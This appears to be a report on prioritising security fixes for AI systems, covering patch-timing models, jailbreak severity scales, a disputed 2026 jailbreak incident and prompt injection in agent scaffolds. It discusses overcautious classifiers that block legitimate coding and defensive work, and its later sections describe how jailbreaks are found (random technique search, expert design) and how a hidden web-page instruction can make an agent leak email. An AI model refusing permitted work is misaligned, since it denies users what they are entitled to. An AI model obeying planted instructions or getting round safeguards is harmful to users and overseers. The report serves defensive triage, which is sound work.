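Waiting to install a patch lowers the chance of installing a faulty one, because other people try it first, but raises the chance of a breach as attack tools spread. A study of 112 patches from 1999 to 2001 found that vendors later revised or withdrew 20, and that the median time before a problem came to light was 17.5 days. It suggested installing patches after either 10 or 30 days. The available data did not allow an estimate of the chance of a breach, so each administrator has to make their own. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams treat patch timing in large organisations as a similar trade-off, between keeping information confidential and keeping systems available.

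These models measure time from a patch's release, whereas the lead-time rule measures it from before anyone has started the fix. The two approaches are compatible, because starting early leaves more time for testing. AI developers also need that time, because a rushed classifier can block legitimate users, just as a rushed patch can crash a server.

Installing a patch often takes longer than writing it. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models how patching and exploitation proceed for a typical flaw. In its model, the share of systems that attackers can exploit peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. Installing patches faster reduces that share more than writing them faster does. Under the lead-time rule, shortening the 18-month fix to a year would save about $2.9 million, so a team should try to shorten the work as well as start it earlier.

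The rule's main assumption, that the attack rate rises, conflicts with evidence about ordinary flaws. Shaffer and Voicu fitted a curve to the time between publication and listing for 1,362 flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The risk of exploitation fell with age, and at the steep end of the range they recommend, a flaw's daily risk on day 90 is about a tenth of its risk on day 1. They think it unlikely that risk rises with age.

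This finding doesn't rule out a rising rate for a high-skill attack. The data include only exploited flaws. Attackers exploit the easy ones first, so the average risk among the remaining flaws falls even if no individual flaw has become safer. Still, a falling rate is the better default. A team should assume a rising one only if it can name what will make the attack easier, such as a model that already completes most of the steps.

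### Estimating how fast the cost falls

Several price changes described in earlier sections give a rough idea of h:

| Attack or task | Change in cost | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 collision, 2012 to 2020 | $2.77 million to $11,000 | about a year |
| Cyber tasks, Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2 | $15.17 to $6.12 in 4 months | 3 months |
| Cyber tasks, Opus 4.5 to DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 to $0.28 in 5 months | under 1 month |
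| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | $429 to $168 in about 2 months | 6 weeks |

The last three rows cover only the cost of using the model, so the total cost of an attack falls more slowly. Once a model can do its part for $168, halving that cost again saves the attacker only $84. If a team ignored this and set h to one month, the formula would predict an absurd 2,600 or so successful attacks a year on the flaw with the 18-month fix.

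Measurements of AI progress are useful for checking whether h is plausible, but they do not measure cost. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubled every 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, yet the next two models substantially exceeded the trend. The narrow range reflected uncertainty about past progress and was a poor guide to later progress.

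It is therefore better to try several values of h than to defend one. The table recalculates the cost of a quarter's delay, in millions of dollars:

| Attack cost halves every | Two-week fix | 18-month fix | Common attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.40 | 23 | 0.5 |
| 6 months | 0.32 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 12 months | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| 24 months | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.5 |

The flaw with a two-week fix ranks below the common flaw in every row, so the team can rank it without knowing h. The flaw with an 18-month fix ranks first in all but the last row, though its score varies more than fifty-fold. Effort to estimate h should go to flaws with long lead times.

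### When the cost drops suddenly

Some of the recent changes have been abrupt. An attacker who relied on OpenAI's models could not carry out the attack in AISI's Zero Energy test with GPT-5.6 Sol, but could do so for a few hundred dollars with its successor. Such a jump may not require a new product, so a team that watches only for new model names could miss it. A later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the version AISI had tested earlier, and it was the first model to solve another range, Cooling Tower.

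Suppose the rate of each rare attack stays at 0.01 a year until somebody releases a tool, then jumps to 0.2, the same as the common attack's. Until a release, the chance of one within the next year stays at 50%. Delaying a fix by a quarter then has an expected cost of $0.75 million for the two-week fix and $3.5 million for the 18-month fix, so both rare flaws now rank above the common one.

For the two-week fix, though, the team could instead wait and start work on the day the tool appears. It would then be exposed to the higher rate for only two weeks, at an expected cost of about $0.8 million. Waiting to start the 18-month fix would expose the team for 18 months and cost $30 million. If the team commits to dropping other work when the tool appears, the expected cost of postponing the two-week fix for a quarter falls to $0.34 million, below that of the common flaw. The expected cost of postponing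 the 18-month fix falls only to $3.0 million.

Economists have made a similar case for waiting. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender who doesn't know which of 25 attacks is cheapest, facing an attacker who does and always chooses it. Under moderate uncertainty, a defender with only one chance to invest buys 12 defences and earns a 31% return on security spending. A defender who can add defences after seeing attacks starts with nine and suffers more attacks, but earns 53%. When uncertainty is very high, a defender who can't add defences later buys none.

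Waiting is worthwhile in this model because each attack causes a $25,000 loss on a $1 million asset and the defender can respond in the next round. Those conditions fit a jailbreak that a retrained classifier can block within days, but not a flaw that takes 18 months to fix or an attack that destroys most of the asset's value. Böhme and Moore also found that when defences have large upfront costs, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them at the start.

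Waiting also works only if a signal arrives in time. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) uses a model in which evidence of exploitation appears one period after the attacks begin and a repair takes effect one period after that, so a team that waits for evidence suffers at least two periods of losses. The release of a public attack tool is a better trigger for starting the repair than a recorded attack, but the team won't see the release of a private one.

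### When attackers barely respond to cost

The rule assumes that attacks double when their cost halves, which may greatly overestimate the increase. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* disputes that cheaper discovery of flaws makes attackers proportionally more capable. It cites Verizon figures in which exploited vulnerabilities account for 20% of breaches and stolen or misused credentials for 22%. An attacker who can log in with a stolen password gains little from a cheaper exploit.

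*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked experts whether AI would lead each attacker to make more attempts. Some argued that AI speeds up the slowest work and lets more members of a team attack in parallel. Others replied that every extra attempt risks detection and needs infrastructure, and that people still have to check the model's output. The experts moderately agreed that gains from weaker models would be real but limited. For the most capable models, they disagreed fundamentally about which effect would be larger.

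If the cost halves every six months and each halving raises the attack rate by only 19%, the rate doubles every two years. The results then match the last row of the table above, where the common flaw ranks first. The attack rate could also rise unevenly. In the work-averse attacker model, attackers don't use an exploit until it becomes cheap enough to be profitable, and then they adopt it quickly.

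The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether attackers are responding weakly or just late. In late November the NCSC said the rise had begun in September, but on 3 November *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. These statements cover slightly different things, but they suggest that attacks can increase for two months or more before the public record shows it. One quiet quarter is therefore not enough for a team to conclude that attackers don't respond when attacks become easier.

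### Losses that cannot be undone, and attackers already inside

The formula counts every successful attack as a new loss, but some losses happen only once. After a model's weights are first stolen, for example, further thefts may add little. Using the chance of at least one successful attack instead of the expected number lowers the cost of delaying the 18-month fix only from $2.4 million to $2.2 million, because attacks are still rare. The correction matters more when the expected number of attacks approaches one.

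Irreversibility affects the case for waiting much more. *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags, 2018) summarises an influential argument by Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn for holding back part of a security budget until a breach shows where to spend it. That approach depends on the first incident being "non-catastrophic". If the first incident is the theft the team wanted to prevent, the team learns where to spend the money too late to prevent it.

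Chronopoulos and colleagues also examine a firm that can suspend operations while it installs a patch. They find that greater uncertainty about the cost of attacks makes this option more valuable. Suspension is expensive, but it ends the exposure immediately, so a developer that could suffer an irreversible loss should find out in advance which services it could switch off.

Attacks can also become permanently easier. The Blackhole exploit kit declined after its developer's arrest, but AISI notes that the public release of a capable model's weights is permanent. A team can hope that a rented tool will disappear, but should treat the higher attack rate as permanent if the ability comes from an open-weight model.

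The estimate needs a separate term for skilled attackers who are already using a flaw in secret, because their attack rate doesn't depend on the attack becoming easier. If they succeed a times a year, each quarter's delay adds L × a × 0.25 to the expected loss. For the two-week fix, a rate of 0.74% a year would raise its cost of delay above that of the common flaw. As a starting point, the yearly rate of independent discovery in the RAND study was 5.7%. If one finder in eight carried out a successful attack, the attack rate would be about 0.7%. This calculation is crude, but it shows that a small chance of hidden attacks can justify fixing a serious flaw now, especially when the fix is quick.

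Fixing a flaw does not remove an attacker who has already used it. *When to Reset Your Keys* (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, 2016) studies defenders who do not know how often stealthy attackers strike. Its method learns how often to renew security measures, such as keys, and over time does nearly as well as the best fixed schedule. If a developer suspects hidden use of a flaw, it makes sense to replace credentials regularly without waiting for proof of a break-in.

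### Objections to weighting future attacks

One objection to the lead-time rule is that it makes guesses look like measurements. It requires an estimate of the future chance of a breach, and Beattie and colleagues could not estimate even the current chance from their data. Ranges help if the team uses them to check whether the order of fixes changes, but averaging them can mislead. In the table of halving times, the four scores for the 18-month fix average $6.7 million, but nearly all of that comes from the row with the fastest decline.

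The order of repairs can stay stable even when the inputs are uncertain. Shaffer and Voicu varied their estimates of how well an organisation's defences work in 1,000 simulated trials. The top five repairs stayed the same, and only items with similar scores in the middle of the list changed places. But they did not vary the growth of attacks, which can have a much larger effect.

In the baseline model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), attackers' net growth rate is 0.15, defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and patch them at 0.20, and the expected total is 34 exploits. Doubling both sides' abilities raises attacker growth to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and patching to 1.20. Attacker growth then exceeds the discovery rate, so the expected number of exploits has no upper limit. Planners therefore can't safely assume that equal AI progress on both sides will cancel out, or that a small error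 in the growth rate will have a small effect.

Another objection is that flaws with a tiny probability of an enormous loss will fill the top of the queue. An attack with a one-in-a-million annual chance of causing a trillion-dollar loss has the same expected cost as each rare attack in the example, and nobody can tell whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion. Anyone who favours a particular flaw can also raise L or shorten h until it ranks first.

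The team could avoid the most extreme scores by capping the attack rate, on the assumption that a rare attack will never become more frequent than comparable attacks that are already easy. With a cap of 0.2 attacks a year, the score of the 18-month fix under three-month halvings drops from $23 million to $5 million. The score under six-month halvings doesn't change, because the rate never reaches the cap.

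Capping the loss is harder to defend, because a ceiling based on what the company could pay would ignore harm to everyone else, and some of these losses could exceed that ceiling. A better rule is to require evidence, such as a demonstration in an isolated system or a list of the steps attackers cannot yet carry out, before a flaw with an extreme loss enters the ranking. If nobody can supply either, senior staff can review the flaw separately without making up a probability.

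The strongest practical objection to planning for future attacks is that it takes effort away from stopping present ones. Organisations fix only 6.6% to 27.1% of their open flaws each month, according to figures cited by Shaffer and Voicu. Adding speculative cases can also make the ranking worse. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models triage quality as 1 ÷ (1 + γ × overload), where γ is a team's sensitivity to overload and overload is the amount of incoming work beyond capacity, divided by capacity. If γ is 1 and twice as many findings arrive as the team can assess, quality falls by half, and the team handles lesser flaws before dangerous ones.

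Reserving a fixed share of repair capacity for flaws that rank highly only because of future attacks limits how much current work they can displace. Suppose a team can start ten fixes a quarter and reserves two places for these flaws. They can then displace at most two current fixes, however many alarming forecasts people submit. If no candidate scores higher than the ordinary fix it would displace, the team uses the place for ordinary work.

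The three-flaw example can test whether a reserved place is worth using. Giving the place to the 18-month fix delays the fix for a common flaw by a quarter, which costs $0.5 million. If the growth forecast is right, the team avoids a loss of $2.4 million. If the attack rate never rises, the team still avoids $0.25 million, for a net loss of $0.25 million. The place is therefore worth using if the forecast has more than about a 12% chance of being right. The two-week fix would fail the same test, because using the place for it would save only $0.32 million even if the forecast were right, which is less than the $0.5 million cost of the delay.

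Records of past attacks are a poor test of such a reserve. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* argues that replaying old attacks can favour the wrong patching rule, because real attackers adapt to what defenders fix. A team can instead write down its forecasts of cost and attack rate, then correct them when it rescores deferred flaws.

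## Grading jailbreaks that take expert effort

The lead-time rule requires an estimate of how much harm an attack does and how quickly it will spread. CVSS and EPSS rarely provide either for a jailbreak, so AI companies have started writing their own scales. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which grades jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. The draft deals with rare skill more directly than CVSS does, but a team that uses it for triage has to allow for changes over time, because some of the scores behind a grade tend to fall over the months while others rise.

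### From four scores to a grade

An evaluator scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, such as scanners and public exploit frameworks. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
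- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0.

The evaluator adds up the scores and converts the sum into one of five bands: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times as serious as the one below. If the score for capability gain is zero, the evaluator stops scoring and records CJS-0, even if the technique is public and easy to use.

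The band is a provisional floor, so evaluators may raise it but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: one output is severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; there is no near-term fix; or the jailbreak could combine with other open findings to create a much greater risk. The floor prevents a developer from lowering an awkward result after scoring, but the developer also chose the four scores that produced it.

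Other companies are working on similar ratings. OpenAI wrote in September that it was helping to define a common system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style system. The system rates jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes.

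### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of Java programs. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw, and grades it at different dates:

- **December 2021:** Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw. The jailbreak gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere, so the evaluator goes on to score the other axes and the grade is higher.
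- **Today:** every scanner detects the flaw. Capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the grade is CJS-0.

The model does the same thing in both cases, so a CJS grade describes a jailbreak on a particular date. A team should record that date and the tools it used for comparison. The example also implies that the floor applies only within a single assessment, since a later one can produce a lower grade.

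A jailbreak test also needs to include some flaws that other available tools miss. A jailbreak that could have found Log4Shell in 2021 might also find flaws that no scanner detects today. An evaluator who tries it only on famous flaws, which scanners already detect, would see no capability gain and grade it CJS-0.

Capability gain can also rise, because a jailbreak may work on the model's more capable successor. *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model. A jailbreak that unlocked little of value in an old model could become serious when its successor is released, so each release is a reason to regrade old findings.

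### How rare skill affects the grade

The knowledge of cyberattacks that a jailbreak requires affects its capability gain, while the prompting skill it requires affects its ease of weaponization. If a jailbroken model produces many possible exploits and only an expert can tell which ones work, capability gain is lower because the attacker still has to supply that judgement.

Suppose a specialist spends three months developing a jailbreak and reports it in confidence. It needs skilled prompting every time, but it produces expert-level exploits for many targets. It would get the top score for capability gain, a high score for breadth, a low score for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability. Because the scale adds the scores, the low ones cannot cancel out the high ones, but they can still put this jailbreak in a lower band than an equally powerful and broad one that is public and easy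 to use. The lower grade fairly reflects the danger today, but it can mislead a team that uses it to decide when to start work.

| Axis | Usual direction over time | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | falls | other tools and models catch up |
| Breadth | steady or rises | people adapt the technique to new tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | rises | somebody packages the technique |
| Discoverability | rises | publication, leaks or independent discovery |

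Whether the total goes up or down depends on which change comes first. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so many capabilities that need a jailbroken frontier model today may soon be available without one. The resulting fall in capability gain doesn't make anyone safer, because attackers can then get the same help even if the jailbreak is fixed.

A fix is therefore most useful between the time a jailbreak spreads and the time other tools catch up. Suppose a jailbreak found in January becomes public in April, and an open-weight model offers the same help in August. A fix ready by April protects against public use for four months, while one ready in July protects for only one. By September, attackers can already get the same help from the open-weight model, so a fix adds no protection. This qualifies the lead-time rule of starting slow fixes early. If a fix can't be ready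 before other tools catch up, it is worth starting mainly if it will also protect the next model.

On the CJS scale, lead time can only raise a jailbreak's grade. An evaluator may raise the grade if there is no near-term fix, but the draft does not define "near-term" in days or weeks. A team could set its own limit, such as how long the jailbreak is likely to stay secret.

A discoverability score of 0 for a confidential report is harder to justify, because one researcher's silence is poor evidence about how easily someone else could find the same technique. A better test is to have a second red team (people who test a system by attacking it) look for a similar jailbreak without seeing the first report. If they find one within a few days, discoverability should not be 0.

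### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic and its partners started work on the scale after a dispute over one jailbreak. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected defenders. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

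The Commerce Department and Anthropic had not agreed on how serious the jailbreak was. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Officials said the report of the jailbreak came from a highly credible partner. Anthropic called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak and said it had received only verbal evidence.

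Anthropic then reviewed the report and tested other models. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. On the CJS scale, which Anthropic outlined only later, these results suggest little or no capability gain. Anthropic said the technique had only reached Fable 5's "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution.

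This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the technique, which somebody could try on other software. The comparison is fair only if the weaker models started with the same material and no extra hints about where the flaws were. Anthropic had an interest in a low rating, though it reports that the US government's CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

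Anthropic's new classifier still blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

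If Anthropic's assessment was right, ordinary triage would have put this finding near the bottom of the queue. But because the flaw stayed open, the company lost access to its most capable public model for nearly three weeks. A team estimating the loss from a flaw should include how customers or a government may react to it. Sharing a reproducible test early could reduce that part of the loss, even if the fix has to wait.

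CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. In this case, such a process could have produced the comparison with weaker models before the government acted. CNAS would grade jailbreaks on universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique). Depth, which is not a separate axis in Anthropic's draft, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Depth matters when judging how much skill an attack takes, because a jailbreak that lasts through a whole task leaves less work for the attacker.

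### What skill adds to a search for jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, gives a rough measure of how much an expert's skill helps in jailbreaking a model. In the summer of 2026, the team tried 1,500 jailbreaks on each of four companies' flagship models. Each jailbreak combined techniques from a common pool, most of them adapted from public sources. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

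The tests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried each jailbreak on eight harmful requests per domain. Jailbreaks that succeeded on at least half moved on to 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on at least half of these moved on to the full set of 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in one or more domains.

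| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random tries | From 500 expert-designed tries | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000, if one exists |

The raw counts understate the value of skill because the expert designed only half as many jailbreaks. Per attempt, the expert succeeded about 12 times as often as random search on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But random search needed an average of just 16 tries per success on Grok and 56 on Gemini, so anyone with the software could make up for the missing expertise for less than $300.

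A team should therefore be cautious about deferring a jailbreak because an expert found it. If random search can find others like it, the need for expertise offers almost no protection. The expert and random success rates also had a correlation of 0.93 across the two weaker models and the five domains. The expert was mostly exploiting the same weak points more efficiently, so a developer can use inexpensive random tests to see where an expert is likely to succeed.

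The average costs need some care because they divide total spending by the number of jailbreaks found, including near-copies of the same idea. A second calculation estimates that finding one universal jailbreak and confirming that it is reliable would cost an attacker $102–206 on Grok and $307–581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. An attacker who skips the cheap first screening would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain, but the paper reports no universal jailbreak for biological threats on any of the four models.

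All these prices assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, which took experts to build. The software packages the attack as a tool, much as Metasploit packaged exploits as modules. For somebody without the software, the prices are useful for comparing models but don't show what an attack would cost.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. If n jailbreaks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 0.3% after 1,000 failures. At that rate, an attacker would need about n/3 tries on average. The bound rises as testers try more jailbreaks without success, even if the safeguards stay the same. It also doesn't cover attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be more effective against strong safeguards but which FAR.AI left out because they cost more to run.

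A clean result on this test did not guarantee that a model was safe in practice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that somebody has found a universal jailbreak that gets GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues probably also undercounted successes. When they compared their automated graders with human judgements, they found that the graders missed 24% of the real successes and counted 2% of the failures as successes. They did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the counts don't show how much an attacker would gain.

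### Hours of expert work

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to get past them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests on both. The first model took them 10 minutes because they could still exploit a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

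The change in the kind of work matters more than the number of hours. The first jailbreak needed almost no skill, while the second needed a specialist who could devise a jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of a specialist's time would cost only $1,400, so the barrier is finding someone with the skill.

Later figures do not continue the trend neatly:

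| Target | Result | Expert effort |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's defences, January 2026 | no universal jailbreak | more than 1,700 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | universal jailbreak | within 6 hours |
| Fable 5, by June 2026 | jailbreak for single answers | hours |
| Fable 5, by June 2026 | extended to longer agent tasks | days |

CNAS collected these results, and AISI carried out the last three tests. The results are hard to compare because the targets, requests and attack methods differed. CNAS argues that a method AISI developed in February made jailbreaks easier to find again. If so, an estimate in hours can go out of date even if the model and its safeguards don't change, so it should include a date and the names of the tools the experts used.

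The result for one domain also doesn't reliably predict how well a model's safeguards will hold in others. AISI often found it much easier to get past safeguards on topics other than biological misuse. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak either. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains.

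Another useful measure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put this at 1.4% for chemical-weapons requests to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success after 50 attempts on the first model or 12 on the second. A developer can prevent many of those successes by noticing repeated attempts and banning the account, without making the model harder to jailbreak.

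### The cost of blocking legitimate users

A classifier update can be quick to make but hinder legitimate work for as long as it is in use. The classifier Anthropic trained after the Amazon report flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes running into Fable 5's classifiers during a search for research papers on jailbreaks. OpenAI reported that refusals in its cyber jailbreak tests rose from 59% of requests with GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% with GPT-6 Astra, but warned that the new safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

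Suppose a service handles five million coding requests a day, and a new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of them, or 5,000 a day. If each wrongly blocked request wastes $2 of somebody's time, the total is about $0.9 million a quarter. In the previous section's example, a rare attack with a two-week fix caused an expected loss of $0.25 million a quarter at today's rate. Switching on the classifier now would therefore cost more than it saves. The attack would have to become nearly four times as frequent for the classifier to break even, which would take about 11 months if the attack's rate doubled every six months.

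The developer could instead train the classifier now and switch it on when the jailbreak starts to spread. This removes most of the lead time without blocking anybody in the meantime. The developer would have to keep updating the classifier as jailbreaks change, and they should switch it on immediately if they suspect that somebody is already using the jailbreak in secret.

Developers can also reduce the harm each mistake does. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. OpenAI refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Anthropic expects to keep blocking much ordinary security testing until it has better ways to give access only to known defenders. These blocks weaken security if they keep defenders from finding flaws.

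Some restrictions should loosen over time. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but it regards finding the easier ones as low risk. As other models improve, more vulnerabilities become easy to find, and blocking help with them does less good. A team that regrades a jailbreak should ask both whether it needs a new classifier and whether it can relax an existing one. Any test of the change should include harmless requests. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced an independent index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

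### Who decides the grade

Developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the criteria are often secret and differ between companies, so a finding that one developer rates as severe may barely matter to another. Companies also have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. The writers have an interest here too, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, but their proposal is still sensible. They want developers to publish their criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overrules the expert, its leadership should approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

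Resilient Cyber makes a similar argument about ownership. The writer would prefer an independent body to maintain the scale and suggests the group behind AIVSS, which the writer helped to found. The article also notes that Anthropic's axes leave out where the model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. A developer that sells one model for both uses may need to give the jailbreak two grades.

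0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, already uses a different scale. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives a score from 0 to 10:

- JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × quality)

The first three terms are the shares of vendors, models and subjects for which the jailbreak works, and the last is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works for 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an average answer quality of 80%, so the score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

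The formula has no term for the attacker's skill or for how easy the technique is to find, so a jailbreak known to one expert gets the same score as one posted on a public forum. This avoids scoring a jailbreak lower because it is difficult today, but it also means the score does not change as an attack spreads.

JEF can rank jailbreaks in the opposite order to CJS because it ignores what attackers can get elsewhere. Suppose a jailbreak works on every vendor, model and subject with 80% quality but reveals only what ordinary tools already provide. It scores 9.4 on JEF, while a CJS evaluator would stop at CJS-0. A jailbreak that works only on the most capable of 31 models, but produces perfect answers on every subject, would score just 6.5 on JEF and could be critical on the CJS scale. For a developer deciding what to fix in its own model, the comparison with existing tools is more useful than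 the number of other vendors affected.

### When reports go nowhere

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear topics, but researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that a model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon, but received only an automatic reply.

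A developer that handles a report poorly can make the attack easier to obtain. A researcher who gets no reply, or refuses to stay silent indefinitely, may publish the technique, which would raise its discoverability on the CJS scale from 0 to the full score in a day. A developer that has acknowledged the report and agreed on a publication date at least knows how long it has to prepare a fix.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 comes closer to this. It pays nothing, but anybody can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Researchers can also tell other affected companies. The bounty programmes' agreements do not clearly allow this, so a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may be fixed at only one of them.

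Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, alert every affected developer at once and give them a limited time to fix the problem before publication. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but its usefulness depends on whether AI developers respond.

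## Triaging flaws in agent scaffolds

An agent scaffold turns a model's output into actions, so the same model error can do much more damage than it would in a jailbroken chatbot, where somebody still has to act on the text.

Suppose a model reads a web page and follows an instruction that a stranger hid there. The harm depends on what the scaffold lets the model do. If the model has no tools, the user gets a strange answer. If it has access to a mailbox, the stranger may be able to steal private emails. If it can run code, the stranger may gain control of a server, and if it can make payments, money may be gone before anyone notices. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, makes the same point about SQL injection, a common flaw that lets attackers run their own database queries. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but catastrophic in an agent that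 can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A team can check an agent for these before anyone reports a flaw. If the agent has all three, any prompt injection in it should get a high severity estimate.

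### Minor flaws that combine

As Stephens points out, CVSS base scores, EPSS and the US government's list of exploited flaws don't account for other flaws open on the same network. In the attack on an internal chatbot described at the start of the report, the prompt injection would be rated medium at most, the excess permissions might be only a hardening recommendation, and the badly isolated plugin might not be reported at all.

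Stephens cites figures for 2025 from the bug-bounty company HackerOne showing that reports of prompt injection rose 540% in a year, findings of excessive permissions rose 233%, and findings of insecure plugin designs rose 212%. Part of the increase is probably because there are more AI products and more people testing them.

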